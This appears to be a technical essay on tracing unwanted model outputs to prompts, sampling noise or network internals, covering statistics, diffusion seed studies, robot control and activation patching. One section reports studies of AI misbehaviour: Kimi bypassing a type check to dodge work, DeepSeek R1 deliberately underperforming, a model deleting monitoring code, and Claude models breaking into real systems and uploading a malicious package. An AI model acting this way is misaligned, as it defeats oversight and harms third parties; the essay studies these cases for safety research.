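| Rate before the edit | Rate after the edit | Outputs needed for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 95 |
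| 50% | 45% | 1,560 |
| 5% | 1% | 280 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

About 300 outputs for each version of the crash question are roughly enough to detect the effect of the Nerdy prompt, and ten would be nearly useless. These figures apply to a single question. If the prompt's effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, the average effect estimated from four questions has a standard error of at least 2.5 points, however many times we repeat each question.

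Small samples also make prompts look more different than they are. Suppose twenty wordings all have a true failure rate of 20%, and each is tested on ten outputs. There is a more than 80% chance that at least one wording will have no failures and another will have four or more. Someone who picks the wording with no failures will probably see it fail in use, because its true failure rate is still 20%.

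It is possible to subtract this inflation. If $\hat p_k$ is the observed rate for prompt $k$, $K$ is the number of prompts, $n$ is the number of outputs for each and $s^2$ is the sample variance of the observed rates, an unbiased estimate of the true variance between prompts is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} = s^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n-1}$$

Four prompts with observed failure rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40% have a sample variance of 0.0167. With ten outputs each, the correction is 0.0194, which is larger than the variance, so chance alone could account for all the differences. With 300 outputs each, the correction shrinks to 0.0006 and nearly all the observed variance remains. With one output each, the formula divides by zero, which is appropriate because a single output contains no information about the noise.

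Trying many explanations creates a similar problem. If an investigator tests 20 edits that do nothing, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work. *Decoy-Calibrated Failure Audits for Language Models* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) warns that the largest effect in an audit may simply be the best of many attempts, and proposes a procedure for deciding which explanations are credible enough to report. A simpler precaution is to retest the edit with the largest effect on new outputs.

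### Measured shares for prompts, models and draws

Haase and colleagues measured how much of the variation in language-model outputs comes from the prompt, the model and repeated sampling. They gave 12 models 10 versions of a standard creativity test that asks for uses of a plastic bottle. One version was the basic prompt, five used a strategy, such as giving an example or asking the model to adopt a creative persona, and four made minor changes, such as reordering the information or adding spelling mistakes. Each model answered each prompt 100 times, giving 12,000 outputs. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas. They fitted a statistical model with random effects for the prompt, the language model and their interaction, which separates these effects from the variation among repeated outputs.

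| Source of variation | Share for originality | Share for number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Choice of model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Combination of prompt and model | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated outputs from the same prompt and model | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The 10.83% is the remainder after subtracting the other three shares. The interaction in this table is between prompts and models. The last row includes any interaction between prompts and random draws, because the researchers did not reuse the draws across prompts.

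Most people who debug a prompt use a single model, so the differences between models don't concern them. If we leave out the variance due to the choice of model, the prompt and its combination with the model account for 82% of the remaining variance in originality, but only 31% of the remaining variance in the number of ideas. A tester who compared two prompts by counting the ideas in one answer to each would mostly be measuring random variation.

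How important the random draws appear depends on what we score. A response contained about 48 ideas on average, and its originality score was the mean originality of those ideas, which evens out much of the randomness. The originality of a single idea would probably vary more between repetitions. The shares also depend on each provider's default settings, including temperature.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used a different kind of decomposition to examine claims about which country's values a language model resembles. They gave 12 models 10 questions from international values surveys. To measure sampling noise they asked each question ten times with different seeds, and to measure sensitivity to wording they used 30 versions of the system prompt. These varied the tone and the description of the imaginary respondent but asked for the same information.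 For model $m$ and question $q$ they calculated

$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The ratio divides the sum of the standard deviations across seeds and wordings by the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. It was above 1 in 49 of the 117 cases with valid answers, meaning that the variation across seeds and wordings together was larger than the variation between models. A friendly or combative tone could shift Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on a map of cultural values, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

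The estimate that 42% of cases are above the threshold may be too high, because standard deviations of independent sources don't simply add. If the figures are 0.3 for seeds, 0.4 for wording and 0.6 for culture, adding the first two and dividing by the third gives a ratio of 1.17, but using the square root of their summed squares instead gives 0.83. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as a cautious upper bound. They also queried the two GPT-4o models at their default temperatures throughout, so for those models the measured effect of wording includes some random variation. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they used deterministic settings because Anthropic's API offers no seed, and recorded zero sampling noise, which is a lower bound.

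Haase and colleagues included prompts meant to change the answers, and treated the influence of the prompts as an effect. Nguyen and Ahmad treated it as noise, and chose prompts that should have made no difference. We can't tell from either experiment how much prompts matter in general, because that depends on which prompts we compare.

### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

A share of the variance doesn't show which part of a prompt matters, or why. *Model Forensics* (2026), first titled *Model Incrimination*, investigates both questions in six environments built for the study, where models working as agents do something that looks bad. The researchers read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to form hypotheses about the cause. They then change one part of the prompt or environment at a time and check whether the behaviour changes as each hypothesis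 predicts. Since nobody knows the true cause in these cases, they look for agreement between independent experiments.

The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if it caused harm without realising. The repair depends on which it was. Suppose a company catches a model deleting the code that monitors its actions. If the model was confused, perhaps removing the code to make the program faster, a simple text filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately escaping oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive measures.

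In the post's most detailed example, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check for type errors to a code library and then save its changes. The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, Kimi worked around the check and left the errors in place, contrary to its instructions. Its reasoning often included the remark that fixing them would be a lot of work.

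Kimi used fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. That result would also fit a model that finds long repairs too difficult. When asked about the situation in the third person, Kimi never advised against fixing the errors, whereas a model that had misunderstood the task should sometimes do so. The remarks about effort and the third-person answers make laziness more plausible, and the researchers concluded that it was the cause.

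To test whether Kimi was hiding something it knew the user would disapprove of, they then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. A model covering up a workaround should choose a narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work, and Kimi never did. But the researchers don't treat this as proof that Kimi was hiding nothing, because it may have recognised the test or failed to understand the choice.

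DeepSeek R1 deliberately scored badly in a maths environment whose documents described what would happen to the model if it did too well. The researchers found that R1 often read the documents as an instruction to underperform. *Model Incrimination* concludes that reward hacking, which means gaming the score instead of doing the task, is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones.

Another of the team's tests is less conclusive. They asked Kimi to write a prompt that would help an older model solve maths problems in general, and Kimi often included material from the problems used to check its work. When they made it state after each turn whether it risked doing this, it stopped. They attribute the original behaviour to poor judgement, but a requirement to report on oneself could also deter deliberate cheating.

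*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists several ways such edits can mislead. An edit may leave part of the suspected cause in place or change something else by accident. Two causes may also interact, so removing either one alone has little effect.

In a post on related investigations, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. According to a legal document in the company's files, its main client used the product for mass surveillance. Kimi disclosed such concerns in the email 65% of the time, and never when the document contained only mundane material. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, a much larger drop than from any other single edit. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several motives together.

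Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect in the original scenario. The post reports a notable drop once several other motives were removed, though with one such combination the rate fell only from 18% to 13%. By the formula above, reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 820 runs of each version, so this drop is weak evidence unless the experiment was very large.

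Kimi's disclosure rate varied greatly with the recipient. It disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the board, 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. A model influenced only by ethics should have disclosed it at more similar rates. The ethical content had the largest effect on the disclosure rate, even though Kimi cited another reason more often.

### Rare behaviours

These experiments work because the behaviour occurs often enough to count. If it never appears in $n$ outputs, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, since a behaviour with that rate has a 5% chance of never appearing. Three hundred answers without a goblin are compatible with a rate of 1%. We would need three million outputs without a single case to show that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million outputs, and about 24 million outputs for each prompt to detect a fall from two in a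 million to one in a million.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, asks researchers to state how often the behaviour occurs and to discuss statistical significance when there are only a few cases. It also asks them to list two to five other explanations, such as confusion or role-play.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, makes rare behaviours easier to find by comparing a model before and after further training. At each token, its method takes the difference between the two versions' scores, enlarges it and samples from the result. Behaviour that normally appears once in a million samples can then appear within far fewer samples. This is a good way to discover side effects of the training, but the rate under amplification isn't the rate users would see.

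Investigators can also return to a conversation in which the behaviour occurred and generate many continuations from a point shortly before it. The behaviour may be common in these continuations even if the conversation was unusual.

### Anthropic's security incidents

Anthropic used this method in its 2026 assessment of incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. They happened during exercises in which a model had to find secret information on a target machine. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The company found three incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and later identified a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so repeating hundreds from the beginning would have been slow. The researchers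 instead cut a transcript off at a chosen action, edited the evidence in it and generated new continuations. Another language model judged whether the harmful action still occurred.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model carried out the attack because it thought the internet was simulated. If that were right, evidence that the internet was real should have made the attack less common.

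The researchers tested this at action 67, where the model was about to commit to the upload. When they added evidence of a real network, the share of continuations acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. At action 58, before any harm, the share ranged from 74 to 89% across the versions, and reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 100 continuations of each version.

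A line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped the original upload route, although in 22% of continuations the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. The model's view of its surroundings therefore had some influence, but ordinary evidence changed its statements much more than its actions.

The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came last in the context, 90% of continuations stopped the attack. This fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and to 40% when three turns did. None stopped without a reminder. This suggests that the model's recent actions helped keep the attack going, and that a warning at the start of a long task may have little effect.

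In one run, an internal research model broke into other companies' systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When the researchers generated new continuations from the same point, only 5.5% stopped within ten actions. The original outcome may therefore have been lucky, and that run alone is weak evidence that recognising a real victim makes the model stop. Replacing the company's name with a fictional one lowered the rate to zero. Only a fairly large sample would make that difference convincing, because with a true rate of 5.5%, 50 continuations would still contain no stops about 6% of the time.

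Adding to the model's reasoning a statement that the situation was real made every continuation stop. A neutral statement in the same place raised the share that stopped from 5.5% to 14%, so part of any change may come from the interruption itself. The 100% is therefore better compared with 14% than with 5.5%.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus much less likely to continue. The incident with Mythos 5 looked similar from outside, but that model's reasoning contained a different assumption, which those clues would not have addressed.

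Anthropic also compared models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The scenario stayed the same while the weights changed, which suggests that the difference in rates came from the models. The comparison doesn't show what in their training was responsible, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

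Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between edited versions than in the absolute rates, because the judging model may be badly calibrated. Continuing from the middle of a run also limits what we can conclude. By action 67, Mythos 5 had already been using the real internet for dozens of actions, and some of its later behaviour may have just continued what was in the transcript. The 45% therefore applies to a model that has reached that point, and doesn't measure how often a new run would get there.

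## Looking for the cause in the starting noise

An image model's starting noise, unlike a language model's seed, may affect many outputs in the same way. A goblin in the corner of the programmer's office could therefore come from the noise rather than the caption.

Starting noise can affect the image because the network responds differently to different arrays, even though every array comes from the same Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. According to *Seed Selection for Human-Oriented Image Reconstruction via Guided Diffusion* (2025), K. Xu and colleagues found that images from different seeds are easy to tell apart and that some seeds consistently produce particular visual patterns. *Golden RPG* (2026) reports that the dominant view since DDPM has nevertheless been that starting noise carries no information, because all arrays share the same distribution.

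### Winning tickets and trigger patches

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in Denoising*, Mao, Wang and Aizawa (2023) looked for small blocks of starting noise that tend to become a particular object. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model that works on a compressed picture, so its starting noise covers a grid of only 64 by 64 positions. They divided each grid into 256 blocks, ran one denoising step and measured the network's cross-attention, which is how strongly each part of the picture responds to each word of the prompt. A block that responded strongly to "dog" in the prompt "a dog and a cat" was a "winning ticket" for a dog. The prompt had to name two competing objects because, with only one, the method found blocks that suited anything in the foreground.

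The researchers then filled the area where they wanted a dog with dog tickets from other arrays and let the model generate as usual. In a test with 6,000 captions, the share of objects that appeared in the requested place rose from 12.14% to 21.94%. Tickets chosen with a simple prompt also worked for a black dog or a running dog. Most objects still ended up in the wrong place, though, and for small objects the share rose only from 0.5% to 2.4%. Some tickets also had side effects, such as a bus that came out in the wrong colour, apparently because its tickets tended so strongly to produce another colour that they overrode the prompt.

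Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, started from the finished pictures instead. They combined 20,000 starting arrays with 25 prompts, five for each of five objects, and used an object detector to find where the object appeared. For each array they calculated

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(y)\big]$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the coordinates of the object's centre. They call this "trigger entropy", although it is an average of two variances. A low value means that the object appears in the same place whatever the prompt. For nearly 10% of the arrays, a sports ball appeared in almost the same place under all five prompts about sports balls.

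If a patch of noise is responsible for the object's position, moving the patch should move the object. Ban and colleagues copied the patches with the lowest trigger entropy into new arrays, and an object appeared at the new location in 44.5% of cases. Fresh noise with the same mean and variance produced an object there in 8.5% of cases, and a randomly chosen patch did so in 1%.

They also tested whether these trigger patches are statistically unusual by comparing the distances between two sets of patches with the distances within each set. Trigger patches differed from random patches in all ten groups tested, with p-values that rounded to zero, while two sets of random patches did not differ from each other (p = 0.938). The random number generator treats every position alike, so this difference must arise because the network tends to place objects where the noise is unusual. With thousands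 of patches, even a slight difference would give a tiny p-value. A test with artificial patches was more informative. When the researchers drew a patch with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of the usual 1, an object appeared there 90% of the time.

The two studies seem to disagree about what the noise determines, probably because their prompts differed. Mao and colleagues found blocks that favour a dog over a cat, whereas Ban and colleagues concluded that a patch determines where an object appears but not which object. Ban and colleagues named one object at a time, and when Mao and colleagues did the same, they also found only blocks for the foreground.

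A prompt and a trigger patch can have conflicting effects on an object's position. When the prompt specified an object on the right and the array had a strong trigger patch on the right, the object appeared there in 63.5% of pictures. When the patch was on the left, 35% of the objects appeared on the right, as prompted, and 32.5% appeared on the left. This comparison used one array of each kind, so the percentages may not be typical.

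### Jerks in a robot's movements

Many robot-control models plan in chunks. The model predicts a short sequence of movements from the current scene, carries out the first few and plans again with new starting noise. The robot often jerks when it changes from one chunk to the next. Wang (2026), in *Noise-Space Attribution and Control of Chunk-Boundary Artifact*, investigated whether the noise causes these jerks. If $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, the jerk is

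$$j_t = \lVert a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2} \rVert$$

which is zero when the action changes at a steady rate. The boundary gap is the average jerk over the first two steps of the new chunk minus the average over the steps that follow. A large gap means that the change of chunk was rougher than the movement after it.

Failed attempts were rougher than successful ones. When a simulated robot had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside, the difference in jerk between boundaries and the rest of the movement averaged 0.341 in failed attempts and 0.102 in successful ones. A robot might jerk because it is already failing, so Wang also looked only at the first 50 steps, before the robot touched anything. Over those steps, the figure was still higher in failed attempts, but by less (0.138 against 0.093).

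To isolate the effect of the noise, Wang froze 16 contexts, each a particular moment in an attempt, and ran each with 24 noise values. The standard deviation of the boundary gap within a context averaged 0.040 and reached 0.097 in the most sensitive one. Since only the noise changed within a context, it must have caused this variation.

The next experiment tested whether the jerks could be controlled. In each of four contexts, Wang tried 12 random directions $d$ and kept the one that changed the jerk most when the noise moved a short way along it in either direction. He then varied the distance $\alpha$ in

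$$z' = z + \alpha d$$

where $z$ is the original noise. The gap rose almost in proportion to $\alpha$, with an average correlation of 0.968, until the response began to bend at the largest values. Choosing the direction by its effect makes some correlation likely, but it does not guarantee a nearly straight line between the two ends. A single context on a real robot also gave a correlation of 0.968.

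Whether this works depends on the sampler. In a different robot model, with the same weights throughout, the average correlation over eight contexts was 0.961 under DDIM and 0.114 under DDPM. The DDPM correlation was still 0.114 when Wang removed the fresh noise that DDPM adds at every step, so the low correlation does not seem to come from that noise masking the change to the starting noise.

The sampling formula suggests why the influence of the starting noise can fade even when the whole calculation is deterministic. DDIM sets $\sigma_t$ to zero everywhere, whereas removing DDPM's fresh noise deletes only the last term, $\sigma_t z_t$. This leaves $\sigma_t$ in the middle term, where it reduces the amount of predicted noise that the sampler adds back. Wang similarly argues that DDPM's updates distort the change on its way to the output. Still, the correlations with and without fresh noise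 agree to three decimal places, which is odd, and somebody should check that the setting really changed the sampler.

For an investigator, this means that the same unwanted movement may be traceable to the starting noise under one sampler and not under another.

### From 3% to 72% success

Wang also tested whether steering the noise changes the outcome of a task. Over 43 attempts with each setting, the robot succeeded 79.1% of the time when steered towards smaller jerks, 67.4% without steering and 53.5% when steered towards larger jerks. Chance would not readily explain the difference between steering towards smaller and larger jerks, but 43 attempts are too few to show that steering towards smaller jerks works better than not steering.

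The most striking result comes from a single moment in one attempt. The robot succeeded in 2 of 60 continuations with the original noise and 43 of 60 with steered noise. The continuations were paired, one with each kind of noise, and both in a pair had the same past and the same later random draws, so the noise at that moment caused the difference.

Wang selected this context from 223 candidates in which steering towards larger jerks had succeeded while both the original noise and steering towards smaller jerks had failed. He kept those where the jerk responded steadily to steering, then chose the steering strength using one set of continuations and measured success on another. This context showed the largest improvement of those that favoured larger jerks, and several others showed little or no effect.

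The separate test set protects against a lucky choice of steering strength, and the difference is far too large to come from trying 223 candidates. But the result shows only that noise can determine the outcome at some moments, not that it usually does. The original noise had also already failed in this context, so a fresh random draw might have done much better than 3% without any steering.

It is also unclear whether the jerk itself mattered. Changing the noise changes the whole planned movement, and here the robot did better with a larger jerk. It may have succeeded because it moved somewhere more useful, with the larger jerk as a side effect. In another context, steering towards smaller jerks raised success from 127 to 147 of 180 continuations. That improvement is less convincing because its p-value of 0.0093 would rise to about 0.11 if corrected for the 12 shortlisted contexts.

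### 700 prompts and ten starting noises

People who edit generated images often need to recover the starting noise from the finished picture so they can regenerate it with a different prompt. This is the image version of inferring the noise behind a text. The recovery often fails when guidance is strong. In *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?*, Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues (2026) generated images from 700 prompts, using the same ten arrays of starting noise for each prompt. They then estimated the noise behind each image, regenerated the image from that estimate and compared the result with the original.

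They measured the match in decibels, where ten more decibels mean a tenth of the average squared error. The results ranged from 6 to 70 decibels and fell into three patterns. Some prompts gave nearly exact copies with most arrays, and some failed with most arrays. For the rest, success depended on which array the model had started from. The researchers examined ten prompts of each kind more closely:

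| Kind of prompt | Average match (decibels) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Usually succeeds | 62.62 | 2.89 |
| Usually fails | 11.79 | 3.04 |
| Depends on the array | 40.06 | 23.48 |

Differences between prompts explained 38.9% of the variance over the whole grid, and differences between arrays explained 0.56%. Zeng and colleagues ran each combination of prompt and array once, so they could not separate the interaction between the two from other variation in the remaining 60.5%. But nearly all of that 60.5% is probably interaction, because the sampler and the inversion were deterministic, and repeating a combination should give the same result apart from rounding errors.

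Zeng and colleagues found a partial explanation for the failures that followed the prompt. They added up how far guidance pushed the picture away from its unprompted course at each step, and called the total "prompt pressure". Prompts with more pressure gave worse reconstructions on average, with a correlation of −0.693. The main object also mattered. In a separate grid of objects and settings, pictures of squirrels averaged 15 decibels and pictures of dogs 48. Rewording a prompt about a squirrel on a fence never raised its average above about 17 decibels, whereas the averages for different wordings of a prompt about a cat on a table ranged from 30 to 54. Part of the cat's range may be chance, since each wording had only ten arrays.

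Prompt pressure could not explain the failures that depended on the combination of prompt and starting noise. With the prompt "a plant against a wall", two noise arrays produced almost the same pressure, 22.26 and 22.14, but the reconstruction scored 8.62 decibels with the first array and 64.50 with the second. An investigator who tried only one array would either blame the prompt or see no problem, depending on which array it was.

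### Rejecting, selecting and changing the noise

If the starting noise causes a fault, the simplest remedy is to reject bad arrays before generating anything. Ban and colleagues trained a detector to find trigger patches in the noise. For prompts that specified left or right, they redrew the noise until the strongest patch was on the correct side. This raised the share of correctly placed objects from 57.08% to 83.64%. For prompts that gave no position, they redrew any strong patches, and the objects then varied in position about as much as randomly placed boxes.

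Another approach is to start several pictures and finish only the promising ones. Zhang, Liu and Hong (2026), in *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection*, ran ten noise arrays for 10 of 50 steps, then kept the three for which the network's attention to the main objects in the prompt was strongest. This takes 220 passes through the network for three pictures, or about 73 each instead of 50. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average score from ImageReward, a model that estimates human preferences, rose from 0.061 to 0.197 on one set of prompts. Gains on newer models were often smaller.

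The selection can also happen before the first step. In *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, Kim and Mills (2026) trained small networks to predict a preference score from the prompt and the starting noise, then generated a picture only from the noise array with the highest predicted score. Predictors that did not use the image model gave better average gains than those that did, and needed much less computation. This is further evidence that the array contains usable information before generation begins.

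Selection is limited to the noise already in the pool, so other researchers change the noise. Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Determinism of Randomness*, run the network once with the prompt and once without it, then shift the noise array slightly according to the difference between the two outputs. The refined noise in *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* differs from the original mainly in small, broad variations across the array. Using this noise instead of guidance makes generation about twice as fast. Researchers have also adjusted the starting noise to stop image models from copying training pictures.

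Optimising an array for each prompt can take a lot of computation. One such method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison needed 550 passes per picture, and it did sometimes better and sometimes worse than their selection method. Another, InitNO, scored below random noise on Stable Diffusion 1.4, although Ban and colleagues had found that it slightly improved the placement of objects. Both teams were comparing InitNO, which neither had developed, with a method of their own.

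Changing the noise too much can also spoil the picture, because the network learned to work with Gaussian arrays. Mao and colleagues found that generation failed when their assembled arrays were too far from Gaussian. In *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of methods that alter the noise, and build their starting noise from the prompt instead.

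These remedies can also reduce variety. If a service always picks the array that best suits "a programmer at her desk", its users may get very similar pictures. Some researchers therefore optimise the noise for variety, as in *It's Never Too Late* (2026), but according to *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026), such methods have to balance variety against fidelity. The method in *Couple to Control* (2026) avoids part of this problem by drawing the arrays for a set of pictures together, so that they differ from one another while each remains an ordinary Gaussian array.

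### Is any noise bad in itself?

The main objection to blaming the noise is that an array is bad only in combination with a particular prompt. A developer who deletes array 12 because it spoiled the image of the programmer's office may lose an array that works well for images of beaches. Mao and colleagues partly accept this, since they define a ticket by the object it suits.

The crossed designs support the objection. In a larger experiment, Wang ran each of 192 contexts from one robot task with the same 16 noise values. The context accounted for 59.1% of the variance in the boundary gap, the noise for 1.4% and their interaction for 39.4%. The noise value that did best overall was the best choice in only 3.1% of contexts, less than the 6.25% expected if all 16 values were best equally often. Choosing the best of the 16 in each context cut the average gap from 0.087 to 0.005.

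Getting that last figure requires trying every value first. When Wang trained a model to predict the best value for a new context, the gap fell only from 0.107 to 0.082 in one test. Attempts to turn this into a controller did not reliably improve the robot's success.

Some noise values still seem slightly better than others in general. If no array in the grid of 700 prompts were generally better than another, the averages for the ten arrays would differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.6 decibels, but the actual standard deviation was 1.61 decibels. In Wang's grid, if we treat the contexts as independent, the noise would account for about 0.2% of the variance by chance, but it accounted for 1.4%.

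Such small samples also cannot rule out rare arrays that are bad under almost any prompt. Even if a quarter of all arrays were like that, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

Robot experiments provide the strongest evidence that some starting noise is good in general. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) replaced the fresh noise at every planning step with one fixed array, chosen by trying many and measuring how well the robot did with each. From starting positions not used in the search, a fixed array outperformed fresh noise in 46 of 51 tasks, by as much as 79 percentage points in simulation. On real robots, the search took fewer than 150 attempts per task.

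This is compatible with Wang's results. A fixed array doesn't have to be the best choice at any particular moment if it avoids serious mistakes often enough to finish the task. Patil and colleagues also searched for exceptional arrays, while Wang compared 16. But Patil's team chose a new array for each task, so their results show only that an array can suit many situations within a single task.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison allows a similar test for images. One rival method, by K. Xu and colleagues, picks the seeds that do best on a few trial prompts and reuses them for all the others. The table gives average ImageReward scores on DrawBench, a varied set of test prompts.

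| Image model | Random noise | Same chosen seeds for every prompt | Seeds chosen for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | −0.237 | −0.199 | −0.197 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.278 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 0.813 | 0.803 | 0.814 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.037 | 1.130 | 1.134 |

In the three Stable Diffusion models, reusing the same seeds across prompts gave most of the improvement that choosing seeds for each prompt did. If noise were bad only for particular prompts, reusing seeds should not have helped. In Hunyuan-DiT, neither method made much difference. The prompt-specific method chose from only ten noise arrays and used an imperfect signal, so the table probably understates how much perfectly matching the noise to the prompt could help.

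Some faults seem to depend mainly on the starting noise, and others on how the noise combines with the input. Trigger patches in the noise affect an object's position under many prompts, so a stray object that always appears in the same corner may well come from the noise. Whether a picture can be reconstructed, or a robot moves smoothly at a given moment, depends much more on the combination. Generated human movement shows both effects. In *Retrieving and Refining Winning Noise Tickets for Diffusion-Based Motion Generation* (2026), fixed noise values favoured certain directions and body parts across prompts, but some prompts worked well with only a few of 1,000 seeds.

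The remedy depends on this distinction. If array 12 produces goblins only with the programmer's caption, discarding it is not enough. The developer has to check the noise again for every prompt, which takes extra computation each time. According to *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), methods that remove a concept by changing the weights generally ignore the structure of the noise. A test with a few arrays may therefore miss those that still produce goblins.

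## Looking for the cause inside the network

Most of the variation in Zeng and colleagues' grid came from particular combinations of prompt and noise array, rather than from either one alone. To learn why one combination fails and another works, a developer has to look inside the network, where the prompt and the random draws interact. An image model combines the prompt with the noise in its layers, and a language model processes the prompt together with all the words that earlier draws selected.

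The main argument for internal methods is that if a thousand different combinations of prompt and noise lead to a goblin through the same part of the network, that part explains more goblins than any prompt or seed can. Finding it also allows a more precise repair. Removing the Nerdy prompt does not prevent the goblins that appear without it, and retraining is imprecise. Someone who had found the part responsible could turn it down and leave the rest of the network alone, although changing the part where a fault was found may not be the best way to fix it.

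The methods work on activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. A component is any part whose activations a researcher can isolate, such as a layer, a neuron or an attention head. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another.

### Activation patching

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the network. The "clean" run uses a prompt that produces the behaviour, and the researcher saves its activations. The "corrupted" run uses a similar prompt that doesn't produce it. The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the saved value from the clean run and lets the network compute the rest. If the output moves towards the clean run's output, the component carries some of the difference between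 the two prompts.

The usual measure is the difference between two logits, which are the raw scores that the network gives to tokens before they become probabilities. For the goblin in the crash answer, we could use

$$LD = \text{logit}(\text{goblin}) - \text{logit}(\text{quirk})$$

and the share of the effect that the patch restores is

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

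A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses a version of this formula and notes that values can also fall below 0 or above 1.

The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For the invented figures in the goblin table, this difference is −2.30 with the Nerdy prompt and −4.16 without it. The run with the Nerdy prompt is called the clean run, even though the goblin is the unwanted output. If copying one layer's activation from the Nerdy run into the plain run raises the difference to −2.77, that layer restores about 75% of the effect.

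Measuring the effects of patching in probabilities can understate how much each layer contributes. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), most of these effects add up on the logit scale. For example, there are 0.016 goblins per quirk without the Nerdy prompt and 0.10 with it. If two layers each restore half of the logit difference, patching either one alone gives 0.040, which is only 28% of the way from 0.016 to 0.10. Adding the two percentages would suggest that the layers account for little more than half of the effect, when together they account for all of it.

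The researcher can also copy in the other direction. Copying a component from the Nerdy run into the plain run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the goblin back, while copying it from the plain run into the Nerdy run tests whether it is necessary. If two attention heads carry the same information about the Nerdy style, either may bring the goblin back by itself, but disabling only one changes nothing because the other still works. A researcher who ran only the second test would conclude that neither head mattered.

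The choice of comparison prompt matters too. If we compare the Nerdy prompt with an empty one, we find every component that responds to having any system prompt. Comparing it with an equally long prompt that asks for a formal style would single out the components that respond to playfulness. Some researchers avoid the choice by setting a component's activation to zero, but *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, warns that this can put the network into a state it would not normally reach.

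### Estimating many effects at once

Testing every component by patching takes a separate run for each. Attribution estimates all the effects from the two original runs plus one calculation of gradients, which measure how quickly the score changes as each activation changes. *Conversations* (2025) multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient in the corrupted run:

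$$M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{corrupted}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Here $a$ is a component's activation and $M$ is the score, such as the logit difference. This is a first-order approximation, so it treats the score as changing linearly between the two activations.

Suppose the score is the square of an activation that is 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. The true effect of patching is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, and attribution multiplies it by the change in activation, also 2, to estimate an effect of only 4. If the score has levelled off around the corrupted value, the gradient is close to zero and attribution can miss the component entirely. A refinement called integrated gradients uses the average gradient between the two values. Here that average is 4, which gives the correct effect of 8, but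 the method takes more computation.

### From one word to a whole answer

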